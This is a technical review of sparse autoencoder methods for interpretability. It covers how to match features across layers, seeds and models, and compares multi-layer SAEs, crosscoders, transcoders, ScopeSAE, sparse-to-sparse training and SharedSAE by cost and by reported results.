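The demonstrations of stitching, warm starts and grouping described here all used the residual stream, but attention and MLP outputs account for two-thirds of the training compute for the Llama dictionaries. A team that wants to find where a concept is present, without tracing which block produced it, can leave those outputs out. Training dictionaries for all 32 residual-stream sites would take 8.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Training them at only four depths would take about 1.0 × 10²⁰, or 4% of the original total for all residual-stream, attention and MLP sites.

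## Matching features between separately trained dictionaries

A team that trains a dictionary at every layer ends up with many unconnected lists of features. Feature 500 at layer 10 need not have anything to do with feature 500 at layer 11, because each training run fills its slots in its own order. To follow a concept through the model, the team has to work out which feature in one list corresponds to which feature in the next. (Dictionaries linked during training avoid this step.)

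### Comparing directions or activations

The cheapest method compares decoder directions. If feature $i$ of one dictionary writes along $d_i$ and feature $j$ of another writes along $d'_j$, both of length one, their cosine similarity is

$$S_{ij} = d_i \cdot d'_j.$$

Matching features this way takes only the weights and no text, but both dictionaries have to use the same coordinates. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) had to train their own attention dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B because the ones in Gemma Scope take vectors with 2,048 entries, while residual stream vectors have 2,304.

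The alternative is to run both dictionaries on the same tokens and correlate the activations of every pair of features. This takes more compute, but it works between sites with unrelated coordinates. Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) used it in *Semantic Convergence* to match features of Gemma 2 2B with features of Gemma 2 9B. At the best pair of layers, the matched features had an average correlation of 0.70.

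Matching features by the tokens they fire on can give different results from matching them by cosine similarity. If a concept's direction rotates between two layers, features that detect it at each layer will still fire on the same tokens, but their cosine similarity will be lower. Two features can also write in nearly the same direction but fire on different tokens, as the Pythia-160M features for "the" and for possessives do.

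### Best match and best assignment

Given a table of similarities, a researcher still has to decide who is paired with whom. Suppose two dictionaries have three features each:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Picking each A feature's best match sends both A1 and A2 to B1 and leaves B2 without a partner. One-to-one assignment forbids this. It looks for the pairing $\pi$ with the largest total similarity,

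$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i S_{i,\pi(i)},$$

which the Hungarian algorithm finds without trying every possibility. Here the answer is A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3, with a total of 2.3, so A1 loses its best match. A simpler one-to-one method, which Son and colleagues used, repeatedly takes the most similar pair still available. It would start with A1–B1, leave A2 with B2 at a similarity of 0.3, and reach a total of only 1.9.

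The correct pairing depends on what the model does. If feature B1 in one dictionary has absorbed the roles of both A1 and A2 in the other, best-match pairing is correct and one-to-one assignment hides the merger. When the dictionaries are the same size, one-to-one assignment also gives every feature a partner, even features with no counterpart, so a researcher needs to set a minimum similarity for a pair to count.

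In large dictionaries, the choice of matching method may matter less than the example suggests. Paulo and Belrose compared both methods on dictionaries trained with different seeds and found that most features had the same similarity score under either method. The proportion of features they counted as shared hardly changed.

### Matching across the layers of Gemma 2

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024, *Mechanistic Permutability*) applied one-to-one assignment to Gemma Scope's residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2. Their method minimises the squared distance between the weights of matched features. For decoder directions of length one, this is the same as maximising cosine similarity $S_{ij}$, because the squared distance is $2 - 2S_{ij}$.

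Balagansky and colleagues first "fold" each feature's JumpReLU threshold $\theta_i$ into the weights. They divide the feature's encoder row by $\theta_i$, multiply its decoder direction by $\theta_i$, and set the threshold to 1. The reconstruction stays the same, but the decoder vector now has length $\theta_i$. Activation vectors grow from layer to layer and the thresholds grow with them, so the researchers expected folded weights to reflect the scale of each layer's activations.

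The algebra shows what folding does to a decoder match. The squared distance between two folded directions is

$$\|\theta_i d_i - \theta'_j d'_j\|^2 = \theta_i^2 + \theta_j'^2 - 2\,\theta_i\theta'_j S_{ij}.$$

The first two terms add up to the same total for every one-to-one pairing, so folding amounts to weighting each cosine by the product of the two features' thresholds. In the table above, suppose A1 and B1 have thresholds of 4 and the other features have thresholds of 1. The weighted cosine of A1–B1 is then 14.4, and the best assignment changes to A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3. Folding therefore corrects for differences between features, but multiplying every threshold in the later layer by the same factor would not change the pairing.

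Evidence that folding helps is mixed. Balagansky and colleagues had a language model make about 1,600 comparisons of the Neuronpedia descriptions of matched features, and it rated folded matches closer in meaning. When Laptev and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, matched layers 14 and 15, folding had almost no effect on the pairing unless they also used the encoder's offsets. Simply matching each feature to the one with the highest cosine similarity predicted the next layer's activations better than any of the one-to-one pairings.

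Match quality depended heavily on depth. Before layer 10, the language model rated almost none of the matched descriptions as having the same meaning. That share rose from layer 10 onwards, and features starting at layers 10, 12 and 20 stayed noticeably similar to their matches for about five layers.

Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame the early failures on uneven sparsity. That explanation fits layers 0 to 4, where L0 ranges from 59 to 141, but it fits layers 5 to 9 less well, because L0 stays between 68 and 73 there. Poor feature descriptions may also explain some of the failures, since matched features in early layers did sometimes fire together.

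A researcher can match features across distant layers by chaining the matches between neighbouring ones, but errors build up. If 90% of matches were correct at each step and the errors were independent, about 59% would be correct after five steps. Balagansky and colleagues found that chained matches worked for nearby layers but differed increasingly from direct matches as the layers got farther apart.

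They also tested the matches by skipping a layer. They encoded the activation at one layer, renumbered the features according to the match, and decoded with the next layer's dictionary. After layer 10, this raised the model's loss only a little. But passing on the earlier layer's reconstruction did about as well or better, so the result may mostly show that one layer changes the stream very little.

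### Where features appear and vanish

Laptev and colleagues match backwards. They take a feature in the residual stream after a layer and find its most similar feature in the stream before that layer, in the attention output and in the MLP output. The similarities suggest where it came from:

| Earlier residual stream | Attention or MLP output | Suggested origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over from the previous layer |
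| High | High | Carried over and processed by the block |
| Low | High | Newly created by the block |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

They set the boundary between high and low separately for each layer. As a check, they looked at which matched predecessors were active when the feature fired. In Gemma 2 2B, the results were least certain in layers 0 to 5 and fairly stable in layers 6 to 15. From layer 16, a growing share of features came from the residual stream, and after layer 18 fewer came from the MLP alone. Overall, the most common result was that no matched predecessor was active.

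In one example, Laptev and colleagues trace a particle-physics feature from layer 24 back to the start of the model. At layer 7, the feature in the chain is about particle-physics measurements. It has a similarity of 0.82 to an MLP feature about datasets and only 0.30 to the previous stream feature, which is about dark matter. At layer 17, where the theme shifts towards gauge bosons, the similarities are 0.79 for the MLP and 0.48 for the stream. They interpret both as processed features, although the layer 7 feature could equally be called new.

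The same chain ends at layer 0 with a feature described as neglect or care in family relationships. A best match always exists, even if no feature at that layer is related to the concept, so the matches in the early layers of such a chain may be meaningless.

They also removed the predecessors to see whether the later feature switched off. Removing the best match switched it off more often than removing one chosen at random from the five best. A feature with several active predecessors usually stayed on until all of them were removed.

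Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) used a stricter test in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*. They counted a feature as passed on only if its activations had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of a feature at the next layer. By this test, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, rising to 80% in later layers. Two features with a correlation of 0.94 would count as one disappearing and another appearing, so a claim that a feature "persists" should include the threshold used.

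### Causes that cosine similarity misses

Two features can together activate a third feature that resembles neither of them. Suppose the third feature fires when the projection onto the direction it detects exceeds 1. A residual stream feature and an MLP feature each have a strength of 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.3 with that direction. Each contributes 0.6, which is too little alone, but together they contribute 1.2, so the third feature fires.

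In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) searched for such combinations between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M. They removed the MLP feature and called the effect strong if the later feature changed by at least two of its standard deviations. Of 262,735 candidate combinations, 38,125 had a strong effect. In 88.0% of those, both earlier features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with the later one, and in 62.1% both were below 0.4.

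A high cosine was still informative, since 70.2% of the combinations had a strong effect when the MLP feature and the later feature had a cosine of at least 0.7. In a partial test on Gemma 3 4B, the 0.7 threshold missed a smaller share of the strong effects, 53.6%.

These figures count combinations, and one later feature can belong to many of them. The ranking also favoured combinations whose joint effect was larger than expected from their separate effects, which makes a simple cosine match less likely. The 88.0% therefore doesn't mean that cosine matching gives the wrong origin for 88% of features.

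### The shared seed in Gemma Scope

Paulo and Belrose object that the matches across Gemma 2 may partly come from the dictionaries' initialization. They learned from the Google DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope used the same random seed, so dictionaries of the same shape could begin with identical directions at every layer. If some directions moved little during training, they would match each other whether or not the model used them. The objection also applies to the residual stream and MLP dictionaries that Laptev and colleagues used.

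Some evidence counts against the simplest version of this objection. Directions left over from initialization should keep the same feature number in each dictionary, but Balagansky and colleagues found a large error when they paired features by number alone. The 26 stream features in the particle-physics chain also all have different numbers. A large average error could still hide a minority of leftover matches.

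A shared initialization has a measurable effect on feature matching at a single layer. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained six pairs of TopK dictionaries for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M from different seeds, and two more pairs that shared an initialization but saw the data in a different order. At layer 3, about 20% of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.9 in a dictionary with another seed, compared with 30% for the two dictionaries that shared an initialization.

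Answering the objection for Gemma requires training new dictionaries at neighbouring layers from several seeds, with everything else unchanged. A researcher would then compare match rates across layers with the same seed, across layers with different seeds, and within one layer with different seeds. If these were, for example, 60%, 40% and 45%, the shared seed would account for 20 percentage points of the original rate. Changing both the layer and the seed would lower the rate by only five points more than changing the seed alone. Both groups repeated some of these tests on Llama Scope, but that answers the objection only if the Llama Scope dictionaries started from different seeds.

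### Sparse combinations of features

One-to-one matching cannot describe a feature that another dictionary divides into parts. In the earlier example with colours and shapes, the wide dictionary's "red circle" feature has a cosine of 0.71 with "red" and 0.71 with "circle" in the narrow one. A match with "red" passes a threshold of 0.7 and loses the circle. Adding the two narrow features recovers the direction exactly. In general, a sparse combination has the form

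$$d_i \approx \sum_j M_{ji}\, d'_j,$$

where the weights $M_{ji}$ are zero or positive and only a few are above zero. Li finds them by a greedy search, which keeps adding the direction that best fits what is left over. It stops when the combination has a cosine of about 0.9 with the original or uses 32 features.

Li tested these combinations on attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each feature at one layer influences each feature at the next. If $D$ is the earlier layer's decoder, $E$ the later layer's encoder and $J$ the derivative of the model's computation between them, the graph is $W = EJD$. Now suppose combinations rewrite the weights of seed A exactly in terms of seed B, so that $D_A = D_B M$ and $E_A = N E_B$. Then

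$$W_A = E_A J D_A = N E_B J D_B M = N W_B M,$$

and one seed's graph can be calculated from the other's.

Real combinations are inexact. Li scored each transferred graph as one minus its squared error divided by the original graph's squared size, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an empty graph:

| Method | Score between seeds |
|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | 0.22 |
| Nearest single feature, repeats allowed | 0.25 |
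| Combinations of up to 4 features | 0.40 |
| Combinations of up to 32 features | 0.57 |

Allowing features to be matched more than once barely helps, so the main weakness of one-to-one matching here is that it uses only one feature per match. In the earlier layer, a single feature from the other seed fit only 20% of decoder directions closely enough. Another 51% needed 2 to 32 features, and 29% had no close fit even with 32.

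To measure how well combinations of 32 directions fit by chance, Li randomly rotated the other seed's directions, which destroys any correspondence but preserves the angles between them. The score fell to 0.13, so chance explains only a small part of the 0.57. The experiment used one small model and dictionaries trained on 200 million activations, and matches between seeds become more common with longer training.

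### Treating a matched pair as one feature

Even very similar features do not always fire together. Li found that when a feature had a partner in another seed with a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more, the partner was active on 84% of the tokens where the feature was active. The 16% of tokens it missed are enough to change a label's recall.

Some of this inactivity results from the TopK cutoff. On the part of the graph that involves only the first seed's active features, combinations scored 0.85 when they could use every feature of the second seed, but 0.47 when they could use only its active ones. Adding back the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss. The second dictionary's features often responded to the relevant directions, but slightly too weakly to pass the cutoff.

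The earlier ablation test on vision models suggests how similar two features must be before one can replace the other. A pair passes only if the cosine between the directions multiplied by the cosine between the activations is at least 0.87. A pair with 0.9 on both measures fails because the product is 0.81.

A researcher who transfers a label to a matched feature should check both the feature's direction and its activations, and retest the label on text at the new layer. If the best description needs several features, the researcher should make the claim about the combination, because removing only the closest feature could leave much of the concept in place.

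## Training one dictionary on several sites

Matching features after training is difficult because separate dictionaries can divide the same activations in different ways. Researchers can avoid matching by training one dictionary, or a linked set of them, on several sites. These designs differ in the vectors used to compute each feature, the vectors it helps reconstruct, and the loss function.

### The same weights at every layer

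The multi-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues is an ordinary TopK autoencoder with an unusual training set. It reads one residual-stream vector at a time and reconstructs the same vector, but the vectors come from every layer. A 12-layer model therefore supplies 12 training examples per token. Each feature has the same encoder and decoder directions at every layer, so there is nothing to match. The loss is

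$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} + \alpha\,\|e-\hat{e}\|_2^2,$$

where the second term is the auxiliary loss for dead features. Dividing by the variance stops the later layers, which have the longest vectors, from dominating the error.

The design needs fewer weights and labels than one SAE per layer, but training takes about as much compute on the same tokens. *Group-SAE* reduces compute by sampling one layer per token. With 32 active features, the dictionaries left 8% to 11% of the variance unexplained on five Pythia models and raised the loss by 0.40 to 0.57 nats. Lawson and colleagues consider these results comparable to those of single-layer SAEs. The same settings did much worse on Gemma 2 2B, leaving 21% of the variance unexplained and raising the loss by 1.48 nats.

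Lawson and colleagues found that many features were active at only one layer for a given token, and that this layer could differ from token to token. They had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers write. They measured how widely a feature's activity spread across layers by treating its activations as a probability distribution over layers and calculating the variance.

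Suppose a feature has strength 3 at layer 4 and strength 1 at layer 5 on one token, and fires only at layer 9 on another. The variance of the layer number is 0.19 for the first token and 0 for the second, an average of 0.09. For both tokens together, the variance is 5.7, about 60 times that average. In the Pythia models, the variance over many tokens was about 100 times the variance for a single token.

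One possible reason is that a concept persists but its direction drifts, so another feature fits it better at the next layer. Lawson and colleagues tested this by using the tuned lens to bring the layers' coordinates closer together before encoding, but this did not clearly keep features active across more layers. The tuned lens is fitted to the model's output predictions, though, so it may not correct every kind of drift.

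A feature may fire at layer 4 in one sentence and at layer 9 in another. It may be detecting the same concept at two stages or, as in the rotated example, two different concepts, so its label needs to be tested at each layer.

### Choosing one layer for each token

RouteSAE, the design in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, also uses one set of weights, but it reads only one layer per token. A small network called a router gives each candidate layer $i$ a weight $p_i$. The SAE then reconstructs the vector from the layer with the highest weight, $i^*$:

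$$\mathcal{L} = \|p_{i^*}x_{i^*} - \hat{x}\|_2^2.$$

This loss rewards the router for choosing layers that are easy to reconstruct. When Zeng and colleagues trained RouteSAE on layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, the router chose layer 3 for 99.4% of tokens, so the result was little more than an SAE for layer 3. However, RouteSAE was a competitor to their own method, and other settings might prevent the collapse.

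Their method, ScopeSAE, chooses the layer that seems to matter most to the model's prediction. If $h_l$ is a token's vector at layer $l$, the layer's score is

$$s_l = h_l \cdot \nabla_{h_l} \log p(\text{next token}).$$

Each layer's score is a linear estimate of how much the log-probability of the next token would fall if zeros replaced that layer's whole vector. Zeng and colleagues standardise the scores across layers, but this can't change which one is highest. The SAE reads the vector from the top-scoring layer, rescales it and reconstructs it with 64 active features. The loss is the squared error divided by the squared length of the rescaled vector. The reconstruction goes back into the layer that the vector came from.

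ScopeSAE used all nine layers, each for between 8% and 18% of tokens. The table compares it with RouteSAE and an ordinary TopK SAE, all with dictionaries of 16,384 features:

| | TopK SAE at layer 11 | RouteSAE | ScopeSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in loss (nats) | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.20 |
| Relative reconstruction error | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| KL divergence from the original predictions | 109 | 83 | 495 |
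| Features counted as interpretable | 2,916 | 2,784 | 5,319 |
| Interpretability score out of 5 | 4.15 | 4.25 | 4.44 |

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The values are so large that they are probably sums over passages of 512 tokens, which would make them about 1 nat per token for ScopeSAE and about 0.2 for the TopK SAE.

The interpretability results are encouraging but limited. A feature counted as interpretable if its activation exceeded 15 in at least four contexts, so the count depends partly on the scale of the activations. GPT-4o scored each feature using only its strongest examples, where polysemantic features often look monosemantic.

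Of 100 sampled features, 87 had all their strongest activations at a single layer, and that layer varied between features. A feature for "act", "acting" and "acted" had its strongest activations at layer 3, while one for "free" had them at layer 11. Anyone who uses the dictionary therefore has to record a layer for each feature.

Training on 100 million tokens took 7.9 hours on one A800 GPU. ScopeSAE needs an extra backward pass through the language model to choose the layers, both in training and whenever someone applies the dictionary to new text.

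### Does the next token leak into the result?

The model predicted text better with ScopeSAE's reconstruction than with its original activations. This could be an artefact, because the rule for choosing which layer's vector to replace uses the token that the model has to predict. The choice can therefore carry information about that token, even though the vector contains none.

Suppose replacing layer 4 happens to make "cat" more likely and replacing layer 9 makes "dog" more likely. Someone who already knows the next word can always choose the helpful replacement. A choice among nine layers can convey up to ln 9, or 2.2 nats, of information about that word, far more than the reported gain of 0.20.

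As a control, Zeng and colleagues chose layers using the model's most likely next token instead of the true one, and retrained the SAE. The loss still fell by 0.206 nats, compared with 0.197 for the original method, so the improvement does not depend on knowing the true token.

Another control used a separate TopK SAE for each layer and chose among them with the original rule. The loss rose by 0.081 nats. Weighting each layer's own increase by how often ScopeSAE chose that layer gives an expected rise of about 0.098 nats. Using the true token to choose layers therefore seems to have reduced the rise by only about 0.02 nats, although this estimate ignores interactions between replacements at different tokens.

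These controls make leakage an unlikely explanation, but they don't show that ScopeSAE describes the model better. The loss fell by 0.44 nats where the model's top guess was right and rose by 0.14 where it was wrong. The pattern was the same when the model's own guess determined the layer. ScopeSAE seems to make the model more confident in what it already predicts.

Extra confidence lowers the average loss if the model was underconfident on the test text. Dividing all the output scores by a constant below one would also make the model more confident. Fitting that constant on separate text would show how much of the improvement requires an SAE. Training on a randomly chosen layer for each token would test whether the gradient rule matters.

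Zeng and colleagues also retrained the decoder with a penalty for departing from the original predictions, and the gain disappeared. They take this as evidence that the choice of layers causes the gain. The evidence is weak, because such a penalty would remove a gain whatever its cause.

They believe no earlier SAE study had reported such an improvement, but there is at least one similar result. The multi-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues lowered Pythia-160M's loss by 0.08 nats with the tuned lens.

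For most uses, the lower loss isn't an advantage. An SAE should describe the model as it is, so ideally it wouldn't change the model's predictions at all. By that standard, ScopeSAE did worse than the ordinary TopK SAE.

### Reading and writing several layers at once

A crosscoder reads a token's vectors from several layers together and reconstructs all of them from one code. If $a^l$ is the vector at layer $l$, the crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues computes

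$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}\,a^l + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^l = W^l_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^l_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each feature has one activation per token but a separate encoder and decoder direction for every layer. The loss adds up the errors at all layers and charges each feature for everything it writes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \|a^l - \hat{a}^l\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_l \|d_i^l\|_2,$$

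where $d_i^l$ is the direction that feature $i$ writes at layer $l$. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 at two layers has a penalty of $2\lambda$ per unit of activity, the same as two single-layer features. This makes the loss comparable to the total for separate SAEs. An alternative penalty uses the square root of the summed squares, which would be only $1.41\lambda$ here, so it favours features that span layers.

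Reading several layers together can separate concepts that can't all be distinguished at any single layer, as in cross-layer superposition. In the earlier example, the MLP blocks in layers 5 and 6 write along a direction $v$ in the amounts (0.5, 0.5) for tests of AI models, (0.5, −0.5) for school exams and (−0.5, 0.5) for ordinary software. A multi-layer SAE trained on these outputs reads one layer at a time, so at layer 5 it can't distinguish AI tests from exams. A crosscoder feature that reads along $v$ at both layers activates at 1 for AI tests and 0 for the other two. A feature that reads along $v$ at layer 5 and $-v$ at layer 6 fires only for exams, and reversing both signs gives a feature that fires only for software.

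Lindsey and colleagues compared one crosscoder, trained on all 18 residual-stream layers of a model, with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, because one feature could represent a concept that persisted through many layers. But at large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much compute as the separate SAEs to reach the same loss. Limiting each feature to a few neighbouring layers did not give a better trade-off. The researchers describe all these results as preliminary.

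Most of the crosscoder's features were strongest at one layer and weakened, often gradually, in the layers before and after it. Their directions changed considerably between layers but stayed more similar than chance would predict. This doesn't necessarily contradict the single-layer activity in multi-layer SAEs, because the two designs measure different things. A crosscoder feature has one activation per token for all layers, so it can't switch off at one layer and stay on at another. Its decoder shows the layers where a concept usually appears, not where it appears on a particular token.

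Representing a persistent feature once, instead of once per layer, also makes circuits easier to read. Suppose two features are present in five successive layers, and the model combines them into a third that is present in the last three. Separate SAEs for each layer would have 13 features in total, while an ideal crosscoder would have three. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the simpler causal description probably differs from what the model does.

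A crosscoder that reads every layer can use later activations to explain earlier ones, which makes causal claims difficult. A weakly causal crosscoder avoids this because each feature reads one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones. It needed three to four times as many features to match the unrestricted version. It also cannot combine the two MLP outputs in the example, because no feature reads both.

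### Transcoders

An SAE describes a vector but not the calculation that produced it. A transcoder reads an MLP block's input $x$ and predicts the block's output $y$ from a sparse code, with the reconstruction loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|y - \hat{y}(f(x))\|_2^2.$$

If a researcher holds the model's attention patterns and normalisation fixed, a transcoder feature with activation $f_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ directly adds $f_i\,(w_j \cdot d_i)$ to the pre-activation of a later transcoder feature with encoder direction $w_j$. With SAEs on the residual stream, this effect would be harder to calculate because the MLP's non-linear function would lie between the two features. The transcoder may still compute its output differently from the MLP, since the loss compares only their outputs.

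A skip transcoder adds a matrix that maps $x$ directly to the output, so the features don't have to represent the linear part of the block. McDougall and colleagues found that this reduced the error at a given sparsity.

In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads one MLP block's input and helps predict the outputs of that block and every later one:

$$\hat{y}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{s \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{s\to\ell} f^{(s)}.$$

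Training minimises the total error across all blocks plus a sparsity penalty. McDougall and colleagues compared attribution graphs from cross-layer and single-layer transcoders. The cross-layer graphs generally needed fewer features to account for the same share of influence on the model's answer.

### Why the cost grows with the square of the number of layers

Suppose each of $L$ layers has vectors with $n$ entries and contributes $M$ features. Separate SAEs then have $2nML$ weights in total. A crosscoder with the same $ML$ features needs an encoder and a decoder direction for every feature at every layer, or $2nML^2$ weights. In weakly causal crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders, each feature reads one layer but writes to about half of them on average, so the number of weights is

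$$nML + nM\,\frac{L(L+1)}{2}.$$

Separate residual-stream SAEs for the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, with 131,072 features per layer, have 34 billion weights in total. A weakly causal crosscoder would have 301 billion, and an unrestricted one 1.1 trillion. A simple implementation uses every weight for every token, so a crosscoder's compute, like its number of weights, grows with the square of the number of layers.

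The compute needed to train a crosscoder grows with the square of the number of layers if the number of features per layer stays constant, but only in proportion to the number of layers if the total number of features is fixed. Training can therefore take much less compute when many concepts persist across layers and need only one feature each.

In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues reduced the compute with software that skips inactive features. In a weakly causal crosscoder for Llama with 150 active features, the decoder would use at most about 20 million of its 283 billion weights for each token. The encoder would still use all of its 17 billion weights, but the encoder grows only linearly with the number of layers.

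Skipping inactive features does not reduce the number of weights in memory, so the decoder was split across many chips. Training was also limited to four layers of each model for crosscoders, and to the two smallest models for cross-layer transcoders. On Llama, a weakly causal crosscoder for four layers would have 7.5 billion weights.

Finally, they initialized the multi-layer dictionaries from trained single-layer SAEs. Joining the SAEs directly would have included the same concept several times, so they worked from the earliest layer to the latest, and each time they selected a feature, they excluded the most similar feature in each later layer. The target L0 started high and fell to its final value over 50,000 steps.

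During training, the crosscoder's decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting points. McDougall and colleagues suggest this is because the single-layer features were already good approximations. As with warm starts between layers, though, some features may have kept their directions only because those directions were good enough.

### Training each layer's code to predict the next

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) keeps a separate dictionary for each layer but links neighbouring dictionaries during training. Each dictionary takes the residual stream before a layer as input and predicts the stream after it.

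Training has two stages. In the first, each dictionary learns to predict the next vector with 64 active features. The second stage allows only 32 and works backwards from the output. The last dictionary learns to preserve the model's output probabilities. Each earlier one learns to make a prediction $\hat{h}^{(t+1)}$ that the next dictionary, now frozen, encodes in the same way as the real vector:

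$$\mathcal{L} = \big\|\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(t+1)}\hat{h}^{(t+1)} + b_{\text{enc}}^{(t+1)}\big) - z^{(t+1)}\big\|_2^2,$$

where $z^{(t+1)}$ is the code for the real vector.

The method took about one and a half times as long to train as plain SAEs, and much less time than cross-layer transcoders. These are the training times in hours on one A100 GPU:

| Method | GPT-2 Large | Pythia-1B | Gemma 2 2B |
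|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAEs | 2.1 | 4.8 | 8.2 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 3.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 6.2 | 18.2 | 34.4 |

To measure how clearly features connect, Kaneko and colleagues multiplied each layer's decoder by the next layer's encoder. For each feature, they then calculated what share of its total connection strength went to its five strongest partners. On GPT-2 Large, this share averaged 55% for sparse-to-sparse training, 37% for crosscoders and 23% for plain SAEs. One feature for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", could be followed from layer 14 to layer 17.

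Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that this measure overlaps with the training objective. A control that learned to map one code directly to the next scored even higher, averaging 77% over eight models, although its features had no decoder for writing back to the residual stream. Part of any such connection also arises because the stream changes slowly between layers. Using one layer's vector as the prediction for the next, without any training, gave a predictability score ($R^2$) of 0.32, compared with 0.59 for the full method.

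Steering is a more independent test. Kaneko and colleagues adjusted every method so that steering changed the output probabilities by the same amount, then measured changes in sentiment and truthfulness. Sparse-to-sparse features had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and their lead over every other method was statistically significant in 12 of them.

Researchers should be more cautious when using these links to claim that concepts persist across layers. Training rewards features at one layer for predicting features at the next, so it may create some of the continuity that researchers then observe. Training also proceeds from later layers to earlier ones, so the second stage gives no reward for keeping a concept that the next layer's dictionary omits. Researchers should check an important chain by removing the earlier feature in the model itself and measuring whether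 the later one changes.

Kaneko and colleagues also tried one encoder for all layers with a separate decoder for each. This design had weaker connections than plain SAEs and preserved the model's output less well, so sharing weights alone did not produce the same connections.

### Dictionaries shared between models

The sites can also belong to different models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary on one layer from each of the roughly billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 500, for example, should represent the same concept in all four. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first aligned stretches of text that contain the same words.

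The loss combines the error in reconstructing each model's activations from its own code with the error in reconstructing them from the other models' codes. About half the time during training, the active features depend on all the models together. The rest of the time, they depend on one randomly chosen model, so that a user can later run the dictionary with a single model.

Used this way, SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for a dedicated SAE per model. It can save labelling work but not weights, since every model still needs an encoder and a decoder. Ognev and colleagues can also attach a new model by training only its encoder and decoder, and keep the existing feature descriptions. They note that Kim and colleagues (2026) seek a similar saving by using linear adapters to attach models to a shared interface, without training a sparse dictionary.

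### Choosing a design

All these designs cover more sites than a single-layer SAE, but each explains only the sites it includes. For example, a crosscoder trained on four layers of the residual stream can't show which attention head wrote a concept. It will also miss a concept that one block adds after one of those layers and a later block erases before the next.

| Purpose | Design | What it reads | What it writes | Training cost |
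|---|---|---|---|---|
| One list of features for many layers | Multi-layer SAE | One layer at a time | The same layer | About the same compute as one SAE per layer |
| Features from the layers most relevant to each prediction | ScopeSAE | One selected layer per token | The same layer | One SAE, plus a backward pass through the model |
| Concepts that span layers or change direction | Crosscoder | All chosen layers | All chosen layers | About twice the compute of separate SAEs for the same loss |
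| The calculation in one MLP block | Transcoder | The block's input | The block's output | As many weights as an SAE of the same width |
| A compact trace of one prompt | Cross-layer transcoder | One MLP block's input | Outputs of that block and later ones | Three to four times the training time of plain SAEs |
| Following features from layer to layer | Sparse-to-sparse training | One layer | The next layer | About 1.5 times the training time of plain SAEs |
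| The same labels for several models | SharedSAE | One layer in each model | The same layer in each model | An encoder and a decoder for every model |
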